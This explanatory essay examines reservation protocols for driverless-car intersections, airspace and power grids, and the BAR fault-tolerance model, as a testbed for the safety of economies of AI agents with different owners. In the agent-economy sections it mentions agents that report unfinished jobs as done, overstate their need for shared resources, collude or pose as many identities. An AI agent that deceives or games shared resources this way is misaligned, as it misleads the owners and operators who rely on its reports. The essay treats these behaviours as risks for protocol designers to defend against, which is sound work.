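# Reservation protocols for roads, airspace and power grids as a testbed for safe AI agent economies

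## What is a reservation protocol, and who takes part in it?

A reservation protocol is a set of rules for sharing a scarce resource. Whoever wants the resource sends a request, and whoever manages it approves or refuses the request before the use begins. Airlines get landing slots at busy airports this way, drone operators get blocks of airspace, and grid operators decide in advance which power plants will run. Computer scientists have designed similar rules for driverless cars at intersections.

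Booking a hotel room involves every part of such a protocol. The resource is a room on certain nights. The request gives the dates and the number of guests. The hotel grants the request, refuses it or offers a different night. A grant carries conditions, such as paying by Friday, arriving before midnight and not bringing dogs. The guest uses the room, then releases it by handing back the key so that the hotel can let it again. Release is easy to forget and causes a lot of trouble. If guests can book rooms and fail to turn up without paying, the hotel will be fully booked but have many empty rooms.

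In a hotel booking, the hotel is the manager, the party that grants or refuses requests, and the guests are participants. A reservation grants the room in advance for a stated time and on stated conditions. A guest also makes claims, which are statements about himself that the hotel relies on, such as that he will arrive at nine or that he is over eighteen. The hotel can check some claims easily and others hardly at all.

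### Crossings, airspace and power grids

*A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) compares its reservation scheme for driverless cars to booking a hotel room. A program in each car requests a block of space and time in the crossing, giving the car's arrival time, speed, size and braking ability. A second program, the intersection manager, confirms the request with restrictions, rejects it, or makes a counter-offer. No car may enter without a reservation. Wrongly granting a request can cause a collision, and the injuries tend to be worse than in other collisions because the cars are travelling in different directions. Refusing a request delays the car by a few seconds.

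In the air, the resource is a volume of airspace for some minutes or a runway at a given time. Airlines request it from a public authority or an airport's slot coordinator. A drone operator files an operational intent, a plan listing blocks of airspace with start and end times, and in some drone systems no single manager approves or rejects it. Aloor, Govada and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Decentralized autonomous traffic management through corridor networks*, expect central management to become inadequate as the number of autonomous aircraft grows, and they test a way for aircraft in dedicated corridors to coordinate among themselves. The worst failure is a mid-air collision. Waiting also uses more energy than on the road, because an aircraft that circles until it gets permission keeps burning fuel or draining its battery.

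The word "reservation" fits power grids loosely, because a plant that offers to run and is granted a slot must then run. The resource is the limited capacity of the network's lines, and the manager is the grid operator, which often owns none of the plants. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) describes the standard model of an electricity market, in which each generator declares its cost per unit of power and the operator works out the cheapest way to meet demand everywhere without overloading a line. This solution sets how much each plant produces in that time slot and the price of power at each point of the network. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment, so a plant that fails to deliver is a problem for everyone connected, and a large enough shortfall can black out a region.

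### Selfish, faulty and adversarial participants

All of this works as long as participants do what their reservations say. Some will not, and the right remedy depends on why.

A selfish participant follows or breaks the rules, whichever benefits it more. For example, a car's owner might set it to pose as an ambulance so that it goes first. A faulty participant breaks the rules unintentionally, through malfunction or error, like a car that stops late because its brakes are worn. An adversarial participant tries to cause harm or disruption even when doing so leaves it worse off, for instance by booking the crossing for hours on behalf of cars that do not exist.

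Computer network engineers have long distinguished crash faults from Byzantine faults. A machine with a crash fault stops and sends nothing more, while one with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including sending wrong data, sending conflicting data to two neighbours, or working correctly for a month and then sending false reports. Because it may also crash, a protocol that withstands Byzantine faults withstands crash faults too, but the reverse does not hold. If a car's radio goes dead in the middle of a crossing, the manager can at least react to the silence, but if the radio keeps falsely reporting that the car has left, the manager will let the next car in.

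A machine that works perfectly but cheats doesn't fit well into either category. In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) noticed that this becomes a problem when machines belong to different owners. Proofs about Byzantine faults depend on an upper limit on the number of faulty machines. If cheating counts as a fault and machines gain by cheating, every machine may cheat, so no limit holds. Their BAR model, named after the initials of its three groups, therefore divides participants into Byzantine ones, which depart from the protocol in any way and for any reason; altruistic ones, which follow it exactly; and rational ones, which depart from it if and only if they gain by doing so.

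They then built a backup service on it, in which members store one another's files. The service keeps its guarantees even if no member is altruistic, provided that at most (n − 2)/3 of its n members are Byzantine, or ten members out of 32. Aiyer and colleagues distinguish two standards for a protocol. Under the stricter one, every rational member does best by following the rules exactly. Under the looser one, members may deviate from the rules whenever they benefit from doing so, and the guarantees still hold.

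The BAR model calls selfish participants rational and groups faulty and adversarial ones together as Byzantine, so it doesn't distinguish a broken disk from sabotage. This is sensible for a proof, since a protocol that withstands the cleverest saboteur also withstands the broken disk. But it is too coarse for running an actual crossing or grid, where faults and attacks have to be told apart because they call for different remedies. Inspections catch worn brakes but do little against an attacker, who can pass the inspection and choose when to attack afterwards. Fines work on selfish participants but don't stop a sensor from failing.

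The model also counts rational members who collude as Byzantine, so the proof no longer holds if eleven of the 32 collude. A trusted authority must also control who joins and limit each member to one identity. Otherwise, one party could pose as many participants (a Sybil attack) and exceed the limit alone. The groups Aiyer and colleagues had in mind were 30 co-workers, 500 students in a dormitory and 50 charities with refurbished computers. They explicitly excluded networks that anyone can join.

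### Safety, liveness, efficiency and fairness

"Keeps its guarantees" can mean several things, and a protocol may provide some without the others. Safety means that nothing bad happens, such as two cars being in the same place at once. Liveness means that everyone eventually gets served. Efficiency means avoiding waste, which Dresner and Stone measure as delay, the extra travel time a vehicle incurs by passing through the crossing. Fairness concerns how the protocol divides waiting and cost among participants.

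Suppose a crossing manager grants requests only to cars from one manufacturer, one car at a time, with a full minute between them. The protocol is safe because no two cars will ever collide there. But it is inefficient because the crossing stands empty most of the day, and unfair because cars from other manufacturers never get to cross.

Some protocols deliberately make milder versions of this trade-off. Dresner and Stone want a lost message to make someone ten seconds late but never to cause a collision. They also put liveness above efficiency by requiring that every car eventually cross, even when leaving it stranded would be better for the rest of the traffic. They do not list fairness as a requirement. Their safety promise covers only vehicles that follow the protocol, gross malfunctions aside, because no protocol can stop a driver who is determined to steer into oncoming traffic. Aiyer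 and colleagues make a similar choice in the core of their backup service, which stays correct however late messages arrive but is guaranteed to make progress only while they arrive on time.

Delaying requests to keep a system safe works only if there is something harmless to do while waiting. A car can stop at the line, but an aircraft in the air cannot simply stop, and a grid operator that schedules no plants when information is missing causes a blackout itself. Safety and liveness partly overlap on the grid, so it is the hardest of the three systems to protect by refusing requests.

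### LLM agent economies

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model plans a step, carries it out with software tools, observes the result and repeats the cycle. An LLM agent economy is a setting in which such agents trade, hire and negotiate for different owners. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example similar to the hotel one, in which two people's assistants try to book the same accommodation for the same date through a third agent. One assistant gives up the booking, and the other pays it in a currency for agents. The first assistant later spends that currency on something its user cares about more.

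It is unclear how much of this exists yet. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a marketplace where agents hire each other and settle payments, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). In November, rival AI companies were reportedly working on common protocols (PYMNTS, *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation*, 2026). But when Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted a selection of companies for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, they found that few were deliberately connecting agents to one another. Walmart's negotiating agents, one of the study's most advanced examples, still negotiate with human suppliers. Tomašev and colleagues' *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which proposes agent markets with auditing and reputation records, is explicitly about a future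 network.

The comparison between an AI agent economy and roads, airspace and grids rests on a few shared features, most importantly that the agents have different owners. *AgentCity* (2026) points out that popular software for running several agents together assumes that one organisation owns them all, writes the rules and can inspect everything. Nobody can govern another company's agent by editing its instructions, just as an intersection manager cannot reprogram the cars and can only grant or refuse their requests. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes agents on the open internet, each serving its own user, with no common protocol and no agreed way to settle a dispute.

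Agents can also make false claims with almost no effort, and the party receiving a claim often cannot observe whether it is true. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent may report a job as done when it is not, or overstate its need when competing for a shared resource.

Agents also share resources that can run out, or that they can't all use at once without interfering with each other. Reid and colleagues give the example of a team of agents that share a daily allowance of paid calls to an outside service. Each agent has reason to call freely, and by the afternoon they have all stopped working. *Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* (2026) adds the examples of files, mailboxes and calendar slots, and notes that a clash is hard to undo once an agent has written to systems outside its own. Current standards for connecting agents do not deal with these problems. In *Agent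 Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) reviewed the main standards and found that none specifies how much an agent may consume.

At least one protocol for agents already has most of the parts of a hotel booking system. *LAP* (2026) lets agents book laboratory instruments. An agent takes out an exclusive lease, which lapses unless the agent renews it. Other agents' requests then fail with a message that names the holder and the expiry time, so that they can queue. If the holder crashes, the lease runs out and the instrument is free again. An emergency stop works regardless of who holds the lease. This design handles crashes well, but it doesn't stop a selfish agent from repeatedly renewing its lease on an instrument it isn't using, unless the laboratory adds quotas or lets urgent work preempt existing leases. *LAP* allows for both.

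### Earlier comparisons, and what a testbed can show

Several writers have looked to traffic for ideas about agents. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare training an agent to behave well with driver training. They argue that agents will also need the equivalent of traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, which are shared systems outside the agent that shape what it does. They compare tying an agent to a legally responsible person with licence plates. Reid and colleagues turn to aviation, where a flight from Sydney to Singapore is routine even though it passes between two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, because both sides work within a framework set by the International Civil Aviation Organization. Chopra, in *Levels of Agentic Coordination*, starts from the traffic jam, with two million agents trying to buy the same concert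 tickets in the same minute. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* draws on autonomous vehicles, financial markets and legal systems, and Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* draws on the tracking of ships.

These comparisons are mostly short. Chan and colleagues give traffic one row of a table and a few sentences, and Reid and colleagues give aviation a paragraph. Few authors seem to have examined what kinds of cheating or breakdown a particular reservation rule survives, and fewer still have treated power grid operation as a model for agents. The grid comes up more often as a place where agents will work. *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) predicts that independently owned AI systems will share the roads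 and jointly manage the grid. In *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) use language-model agents to settle conflicting plans for diesel generators and batteries on a distribution network.

Researchers can use the older systems as a testbed to check whether a rule survives a given kind of misbehaviour. Failures in these systems are a better guide to how a rule will work among AI agents than successes are. If a driver can jump the queue at a crossing by lying about his arrival time, an agent that can lie will be able to jump a queue run on the same rule, because the weakness is in the rule. A rule that has held up for years among airlines may still fail among agents, because its record is only evidence about how airlines behave. Aiyer and colleagues similarly argue that, in their own field, a designer must prove that a protocol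 holds against every strategy the model allows, because participants can invent attacks that the designer didn't think to test.

No testbed can show that a new kind of participant will misbehave as the old ones did. People mostly follow unwritten rules, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) observes that AI agents do not follow all of them and perhaps never will. Reid and colleagues add that agents act faster than a person can step in, that their identities are short-lived, which weakens any threat of punishment, and that many agents may be copies of one design with the same flaw. Copies are a particular problem for the BAR model, which tolerates 166 Byzantine members out of 500. That margin is generous when the members are students whose computers break down one at a time. But if 200 of the 500 are agents running on the same AI model, a single flaw in it can make all 200 Byzantine at once,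 which is more than the protocol tolerates.

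## How does an intersection manager decide who may cross?

Dresner and Stone's rule is that no car enters the crossing without a reservation. Cars and the manager arrange crossings through eight kinds of message, four from the car and four from the manager.

### The eight messages

An approaching car first sends the manager a Request. Its 15 fields include the car's arrival time, lane, speed, size, braking ability and maximum acceleration, which way it will turn, and whether it is an emergency vehicle on a call. In his dissertation *Autonomous Intersection Management*, Dresner (2009) expects cars to make contact from as far as 200 metres away. At 25 metres per second, that gives the manager eight seconds' notice.

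The manager must answer with a Confirm or a Reject. A Confirm gives the reservation a number and specifies when, where and how fast the car should arrive, how early or late it may be, and how it should accelerate while crossing. If the Confirm is a counter-offer, the car holds the offered reservation until it cancels. In the 2008 version, a Reject contains little more than whether the car has to stop at the line before asking again. Dresner's later version adds one of twelve reasons, such as an arrival time in the past or the lack of a clear path, and the earliest time at which the manager will consider another Request.

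If a slow lorry ahead turns off, the car behind can arrive earlier than it booked, so it sends a Change-Request. If the manager refuses, the car keeps its old reservation. A car that can't arrive on time sends a Cancel, and a car that has crossed may send a Done. The manager answers either message with an Acknowledge and erases the reservation. The manager's remaining message is Emergency-Stop, which it sends to tell every car that something has gone wrong in the crossing and that any car able to stop before the line should do so, even if it has a reservation.

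The protocol deliberately hides the manager's policy from the cars, so the same eight messages work with different policies. To imitate a stop sign, the manager rejects every car that isn't stopped at the line. To imitate a traffic light, it answers each Request with the next green period, using the limits on early and late arrival to mark when the green begins and ends. A city could change an intersection's policy without reprogramming any cars.

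### First come, first served

Dresner and Stone favour a first come, first served (FCFS) policy. The manager divides the crossing into a grid of tiles and records which car holds each tile at each moment. When a Request arrives, the manager simulates the car's path across the grid in small time steps, noting which tiles the car would cover at each step. If another car already holds one of those tiles at that moment, the path fails. The manager tries at most two paths, one in which the car accelerates to its top speed on entering and one in which it keeps a constant speed. If both fail, the manager sends a Reject.

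Suppose the tiles are 4 metres square and two cars, each 4 metres long, travel at the speed limit of 20 metres per second. Car A comes from the south and has a reservation to enter at 10.0 seconds past noon. Car B comes from the west and requests a reservation to enter at 10.2. Their paths share a single tile, which lies 8 metres into A's path and 12 metres into B's. A's front bumper reaches the tile at 10.4 and its rear bumper leaves it at 10.8. B would need the tile from 10.8 to 11.2, so in theory B arrives just as A leaves.

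Real cars never arrive that precisely on time, so the manager adds a time buffer. With 0.2 seconds on either side, B needs the tile to be free from 10.6 to 11.4, but A has it until 10.8. The manager sends a Reject. B slows briefly, regains its speed and asks to enter at 10.5 instead, 0.3 seconds later than before. Now it needs the tile from 11.1 to 11.5, or from 10.9 to 11.7 with the buffer, and the manager confirms.

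A time buffer covers more road the faster a car goes. It extends only along the car's direction of travel, so cars in parallel lanes don't block each other, as they would if each had a large fixed margin around it. Dresner and Stone therefore use time buffers, plus a small fixed margin to allow for cars that drift sideways or move very slowly.

The manager puts a longer buffer on the outermost tiles, equal to the gap that cars keep on the open road. Without it, a car going straight could leave the intersection at full speed behind a slow car that has just turned right, too close to brake in time. A buffer that long on every tile would also prevent the collision, but it would rule out the close passes that make the system fast.

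Since only one car can have a tile at any moment, two cars that obey the protocol can't be in the same place at once. Dresner adds that this holds only if no car moves so fast that an overlap falls between two steps of the simulation. The manager also has to trust the size and abilities stated in each car's Request, because it uses them to simulate the car's path.

The name "first come, first served" (FCFS) is slightly misleading. If the manager refuses car B because of car A's reservation, and car C then asks for a path that crosses neither of theirs, C gets its reservation and may cross before B. Zhong, Nejad and Lee (2020), in the survey *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management*, found that most research on such crossings uses FCFS, and they list this change of order among its weaknesses. Another weakness is that a road with more lanes tends to get a larger share of the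 crossing, because more of its cars are at the front of a lane and can ask at the same time. They also found no study that set the manager a deadline for its calculations, which is a serious omission when a car is eight seconds away.

### Why a lost message costs only time

Radio messages can get lost, and a sender can't tell whether a message has arrived until it gets an answer. Dresner and Stone have each sender assume whatever is safest. A car that has sent a Request assumes that the manager did not receive it, while a manager that has sent a Confirm assumes that the car received it and is coming. The receiver uses digital signatures to detect garbled messages, which it treats as lost.

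If B's Request goes missing, the manager reserves nothing and sends nothing. B has no Confirm, so it slows down and asks again.

If the Confirm is lost, the manager keeps the tile reserved for B while B acts as if it has no reservation. The tile stays empty, and the manager may needlessly reject another car. But B's unused reservation doesn't block B's own next attempt, because the manager checks only for tiles that other cars hold.

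Dresner and Stone don't discuss a lost Cancel, but the same reasoning applies. The manager holds tiles for a car that isn't coming, so they go unused. The car receives no Acknowledge and can send the Cancel again. It must not cross after all, because the Cancel may have arrived and only the Acknowledge been lost, in which case the manager may already have given the tiles to another car.

A lost answer to a Change-Request is harder to handle. Suppose a car has a reservation and asks for an earlier one. The manager agrees, frees the old tiles and sends a Confirm, which never arrives. Under the 2008 rules, a car follows the last Confirm it received, so this car keeps to its old reservation, whose tiles the manager may have since promised to another car. Dresner and Stone write that lost messages cannot cause collisions, but their rules, read literally, allow one here. The manager could avoid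 this by holding both sets of tiles until the car reports which reservation it is using. This wastes some space, as the protocol does in every other case of uncertainty.

These arguments depend on having one manager with one record. Dresner also designed a version for quiet crossings with no manager, in which cars broadcast their plans and each car calculates who has priority. In that version, a lost message can cause a collision, because two cars that have received different messages can each calculate that they have priority. Every car therefore has to broadcast its plan repeatedly for at least half a second before entering, so that other cars are unlikely to miss it.

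### Deadlock and queues

The first version of the system, described in *Multiagent Traffic Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2004), locked up in heavy traffic. Cars could not turn and had to cross at a constant speed. A car without a reservation slowed down, so when it got one, it crossed slowly and held its tiles for longer. This made the manager more likely to refuse the next car, which then slowed down even more. Eventually cars were reserving the crossing for so long that the reservations overflowed the computer's memory.

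An odd number of tiles along each side of the grid could increase delay, because cars going in opposite directions in the inner lanes then need the same middle row, even though their paths never meet. With two lanes each way, average delay rose from 0.109 seconds on a 2 × 2 grid to 0.131 on a 3 × 3 grid, then fell to 0.043 on a 4 × 4 grid. But the manager's computation grows with the square of the number of tiles per side.

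In a second paper, *Multiagent Traffic Management*, Dresner and Stone (2005) removed the deadlock by letting cars accelerate inside the intersection, so even a car starting from a standstill clears it reasonably quickly. The 2008 version also doesn't let cars cross at constant speed if they would arrive at less than about 10 metres per second.

Queues could still get stuck. Suppose the front car in a lane can't get a reservation and slows down. The car behind expects to speed up soon and reserves the very tiles the front car needs. It can't overtake, so it eventually has to cancel, but by then another car further back may have done the same thing. The manager ought to refuse any car whose neighbour in front has no reservation, but it doesn't know where the cars are. It can only estimate each car's distance from its Request:

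reservation distance = v(tₐ − t)

A car's reservation distance is v(tₐ − t), where v is the speed at which it plans to arrive, tₐ is its planned arrival time and t is the current time. If the front car plans to arrive in 3 seconds at 10 metres per second, its reservation distance is 30 metres. When the manager refuses that car, it sets a limit of 30 metres for the lane. The car behind plans to arrive in 4 seconds at 20 metres per second. Its distance of 80 metres is over the limit, so the manager rejects it without running a simulation. The manager removes the limit once the front car has a reservation. A car standing at the line has a distance of zero, so no car behind it can get a reservation first.

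The estimate is too high for a car that expects to speed up before it arrives, which is useful because those are the cars that take the front car's tiles. Dresner and Stone assume that cars have no reason to misstate their arrival time or speed. But each lane has its own limit, so the rule doesn't protect a car from traffic on other roads. In principle, a dense stream of cars on the main road, booking seconds ahead, could keep a car waiting indefinitely at the line of a side road, although Dresner and Stone require that every car eventually cross.

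The manager also limits how often a car can ask. An immediate second Request would probably fail for the same reason as the first, and the manager would have to simulate it anyway. After a refusal, it therefore ignores the car for this many seconds:

wait = min(0.5, (tₐ − t)/2)

A car six seconds away waits half a second before it can try again. One that is 0.6 seconds away waits 0.3 seconds, and one standing at the line doesn't wait at all. The cars closest to the crossing get the most chances. Dresner and Stone found that these timeouts let the system handle much heavier traffic. (Anyone programming this from the 2008 paper should follow its text. The printed pseudocode appears to have the comparison backwards, and would turn away the cars whose wait is over.)

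### How much time reservations save

A traffic light on a fixed cycle delays cars even if drivers use it perfectly, whereas a car with a reservation waits only for cars in its way. Dresner and Stone calculated the light's minimum average delay in their 2004 paper. If the cycle lasts P seconds and the light is green for a fraction α of it, a car meets a red light with probability 1 − α and then waits for half the red period on average, which is (1 − α)P/2 seconds. The average delay over all cars is therefore ½(1 − α)²P. For a 30-second cycle that is green 45% of the time, this is about 4.5 seconds per car, before counting any time lost to queues, braking or pulling away.

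The main experiment of 2008 simulated a crossing with three lanes in each of four directions, a speed limit of 25 metres per second and a 24 × 24 grid. One car in ten turned. Each run covered at least half an hour of simulated time, with traffic of up to about 2.5 cars per second. As a benchmark, Dresner and Stone used a policy that accepts every Request and lets the simulated cars drive through one another, so almost all the delay comes from slowing down to turn. Under FCFS the average delay rose with traffic to about 0.35 seconds, and it was never more than a second above the benchmark. The average delay under the imitation stop sign was about three seconds above the benchmark in light traffic and grew as traffic increased.

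Dresner and Stone compared FCFS with fixed-cycle lights, a weak baseline because cities also use systems that adjust the lights to the traffic. They cite one, SCOOT, that cut delays by an average of 20% compared with lights timed in advance. The same cut would reduce the 4.5-second delay with fixed-cycle lights to 3.6 seconds, still about ten times the worst FCFS average. The simulator's simplifications are a better reason for caution. Its cars never skid or change lanes before the crossing, and in these runs every car obeyed the protocol and none broke down.

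### Human drivers

A person driving an ordinary car can't send a Request, so Dresner and Stone's policy for mixed traffic, FCFS-Light, keeps traffic lights for human drivers. The manager acts as if there were a human-driven car anywhere one could be, so whenever a lane has a green or yellow light, it sets aside every tile a car from that lane might use.

When a driverless car sends a Request, the manager works out what colour the car's light will be when it arrives. The manager confirms the request if the light will be green and rejects it if the light will be yellow. If the light will be red, the manager runs the usual tile check, and the car may drive through the red light if its path avoids other reservations and the tiles set aside for human drivers.

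How often a driverless car can cross on red depends on how the lights work. If all the lanes from one direction turn green together, the car can do little on red except turn right. If the lanes turn green one at a time, much more of the intersection is free, but human drivers have to wait for every other lane's turn.

In the simulations, when half the drivers were human and all the lanes from one direction got a green light together, human drivers waited no longer than they would have at ordinary lights, and driverless cars waited slightly less. When only 5% were human and one lane at a time got a green light, average delay fell sharply, but human drivers waited far longer than everyone else. In light traffic, they even waited longer than they would have at ordinary lights. Dresner and Stone consider this worthwhile because the other 95% gain so much. They also point out that it gives people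 a reason to buy a driverless car, but people who can't afford one would still face the longer waits.

### What exists on real roads

By 2026, researchers had tested parts of this idea on public roads, but no public crossing appears to run on Dresner and Stone's protocol. *Managed Automated Driving (MAD)* (Mizdrak, Lucente and colleagues, 2026) notes that most work on cooperative crossings, including reservation systems, has stayed in simulation.

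Dresner and Stone describe an early hardware test, a 2003 project by Kolodko and Vlacic in which robots 30 centimetres wide crossed one at a time. The project later used two-seat vehicles with a top speed of 30 kilometres per hour. Fok, Hanna and colleagues, in *A Platform for Evaluating Autonomous Intersection Management Policies*, then built sensing and communication equipment for testing different policies. *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a manager that directed five automated model cars at up to half a metre per second, and then four automated cars and one with a human driver. In *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (2026), model cars crossed without signals and without stopping. For full-size vehicles, *Real-world implementation of maneuver coordination service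 for unsignalized intersections* (2025) reports shorter crossing times on a closed test track, with a system that also accounted for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

*Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches* (Klimke, Mertens and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest thing to a reservation in public traffic. Three prototype cars drove among ordinary traffic at a crossing without lights. Each car sent its position, speed and route to a nearby server, which sent back a time window for entering the crossing and, where necessary, another for leaving it. Unlike cars under Dresner and Stone's protocol, these cars didn't request particular times. One of the two planning methods tested recalculated five times a second and considered only plans that would work whatever the human drivers did. Neither method accounted for pedestrians or cyclists.

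Their evaluation, which combined these drives with simulations, found shorter crossing times and fewer stops. The gain was still noticeable when few cars were automated, though measures of danger in the encounters got slightly worse. A follow-up, *Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic* (2025), extended the planning to roundabouts and a narrowed road, but only in simulation.

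Mizdrak and colleagues gave the roadside system more control. At a junction in Braunschweig, Germany, it planned the complete paths of two automated cars in live traffic, which the researchers describe as a world first on public roads. The cars still had to obey the traffic lights. The researchers couldn't rerun the same traffic without the system, so they couldn't measure how much time it saved. The test did show that the roadside computer could plan fast enough and keep the ride comfortable despite sensor noise and uneven network performance.

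In both German trials, each car checked the instructions for safety before following them, and in Braunschweig it also kept its own backup path in case the connection failed. Dresner and Stone's cars rely on the manager much more. They ignore other vehicles they sense in the crossing, because a planned near miss looks just like an imminent crash. This allows the close passes that bring the average delay down to a third of a second. Nobody seems to have tried such passes with full-size cars in public traffic.

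## What happens when a vehicle or the manager itself fails?

Cars that ignore one another inside a crossing cannot protect themselves when one of them breaks down there. Dresner and Stone stopped simulated cars in the middle of a crossing to test how much damage a breakdown could cause and how far the manager could limit it.

### One stopped car

In each run, the researchers picked a random point in the crossing and drew two imaginary lines through it at right angles. The first car to reach either line stopped and stayed there. Any car that touched a stopped car also stopped for good. The simulation then ran for another 60 seconds while the researchers counted the wrecks. Traffic was near the manager's limit, at five cars a second for a crossing with three lanes in each direction and ten a second for one with six.

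Dresner and Stone compared three responses to a crash. In the first, the manager did nothing. In the second, it rejected every new Request from the moment of the crash. In the third, it also broadcast the Emergency-Stop message, and they varied the share of cars that could receive it. The table gives the average number of crashed vehicles, including the first vehicle to crash.

| Manager's response | 3 lanes, all driverless | 6 lanes, all driverless | 3 lanes, 5% human drivers | 6 lanes, 5% human drivers |
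|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 27.9 | 90.9 | 19.3 | 49.3 |
| Rejects new requests | 2.63 | 3.23 | 2.23 | 2.35 |
| Also warns 20% of cars | 2.44 | 3.15 | 2.07 | 2.29 |
| Also warns 40% | 2.28 | 2.90 | 1.91 | 2.07 |
| Also warns 60% | 1.89 | 2.69 | 1.72 | 1.98 |
| Also warns 80% | 1.71 | 2.30 | 1.46 | 1.65 |
| Also warns every car | 1.36 | 1.77 | 1.22 | 1.50 |

When the manager does nothing, cars keep driving into the wreckage until it fills the crossing and extends into the approach lanes. The three-lane crossing was full after about 50 seconds. At the six-lane crossing, cars were still crashing when the simulation ended, so the figure of 90.9 is an underestimate.

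The runs with human drivers had fewer crashes, partly because they had only a third of the traffic. The manager also leaves more room around human drivers, and the simulated humans watched the road ahead. The driverless cars in these runs crashed in waves, because each change of the lights let cars drive into the wreckage along a new path.

Rejecting new requests achieves 98% of the full system's reduction in crashed vehicles with six lanes, and 95% with three. Cars already in the crossing don't have to receive a message or change what they are doing, and cars on the approach only have to follow their usual rule of not entering without a reservation. Even a car whose radio has died stays out, unless it already has a reservation. Refusal is therefore a good fail-safe default, which is the behaviour a system falls back on when information or permission is missing, so that a failure causes delays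 without reducing safety.

Those percentages understate the benefit of the emergency message because they include the first car, which crashes whatever the manager does. With six lanes, an average of 2.23 other cars crash if the manager only rejects new requests, and 0.77 if it also warns every car, about two thirds fewer. The warning also makes the collisions milder. As a rough measure of damage, Dresner and Stone added up the squares of the speeds at which cars hit something. Rejecting new requests cut this total by a factor of more than 25, and also warning every car halved it again.

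### Why the manager can't take a reservation back

Once the manager has stopped granting reservations, the remaining danger comes from cars that already have one. The manager can't cancel those reservations because the protocol has no message for doing so. Dresner and Stone (2008) explain why in *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles*. Messages get lost, so the manager can't treat a reservation as cancelled until the car acknowledges the cancellation. A selfish car would never acknowledge it, because if the car stays silent, the manager has to assume that the message never arrived and honor the reservation.

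Emergency-Stop avoids the problem because it doesn't free any tiles for other cars. The manager therefore needs no reply and can safely assume that no car received the message. Since the message only signals that something is wrong, the manager can send it repeatedly and send nothing else. A selfish car also has good reason to obey, because it might otherwise drive into a wreck.

A lease would remove the need for an acknowledgement because it expires by itself. At a crossing, it would help only while the car could still stop before the line. After that, the car will enter whether or not it has a valid reservation, so the manager has to keep the space clear.

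Dresner and Stone soon dropped their first plan, which was for every car that received the warning to brake to a halt at once, because they decided it was less safe. A car that would have left the crossing unharmed stops inside it instead, where other cars can hit it. The effect is worst when the original wreck is at the edge of the crossing, where few cars would have run into it. Dresner and Stone give no figures for this, so it is hard to say how many extra crashes a general stop would cause.

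In the version Dresner and Stone tested, cars stop before entering the intersection only if they still can. A car already inside keeps going but no longer ignores its sensors, and it brakes if it is about to hit something. They accept that this braking may sometimes make things worse for everyone else, but they allow it because they have no way to prevent a car from protecting its own passengers.

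### Finding out too late

In the main experiments, the manager detected the crash instantly. Dresner and Stone then delayed its reaction by one, three and five seconds. With a five-second delay, about as many cars crashed as when the manager reacted at once but no car received the warning. For short delays, each second therefore added about as many crashed cars as 20% of cars missing the warning. When they combined late detection with missed warnings, the two effects added up.

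They don't explain why a one-second delay in the warning matches a warning that a fifth of cars miss, but a likely reason is that both let a similar number of cars into the crossing. Cars with existing reservations keep arriving for several seconds if the manager refuses new requests at once but no car receives the warning, and for five seconds if every car receives it five seconds late. A one-second delay lets in roughly a fifth of these cars, and so does a warning that a fifth of cars miss. With longer delays, the damage depends on how many cars crash before the manager reacts. A six-lane crossing with no safety measures has about 1.5 wrecks a second.

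Instant detection is the most optimistic assumption in these experiments. Dresner and Stone imagine that a crashed car reports itself, using a device like the one that triggers an airbag. The manager would then depend on a message from a car whose radio the collision may have destroyed. A car that stalls, much like the first car in every run, wouldn't trigger that device.

The alternative is conformance monitoring, or checking whether a participant is following its reservation. Cameras at the crossing could spot a car that isn't where it should be, but Dresner and Stone expect them to be much slower than a signal from the car. The manager could also watch for missing Done messages. But these messages are optional, cars gain nothing by sending them, and the manager can't notice that one is missing until after the car should have left.

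The simulation also models collisions crudely, because cars that touch each other simply stop where they are. Real cars can spin and push one another into the next lane, which could cause more crashes than the simulation counted, but they can also keep driving after minor contact. The exact averages are therefore unreliable, but the difference between 90.9 and 3.23 comes mainly from whether cars keep entering, so better physics is unlikely to reverse it.

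Dresner and Stone's estimate of overall safety is less convincing. They assume that a crash today involves only one vehicle, so an average of 3.23 vehicles per crash would be more than three times as bad, and crashes would have to fall by about 70% to compensate. They then cite a report in which driver error accounts for over 95% of accidents, and conclude that their system would reduce collisions at intersections by more than 80%. That conclusion holds only if the software that replaces the driver makes almost no errors. The estimate also leaves out failures of the manager, which never broke down in these runs.

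### When UK air traffic control refused nearly everyone

On 28 August 2023, a busy public holiday, a real airspace manager broke down. Airlines that want to use controlled airspace must file a flight plan with the aircraft's type, speed and route. NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company, uses a program that works out which part of each route lies in UK airspace and passes the details to its controllers. After the program stopped, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates NATS, appointed a panel to find out why. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes what happened.

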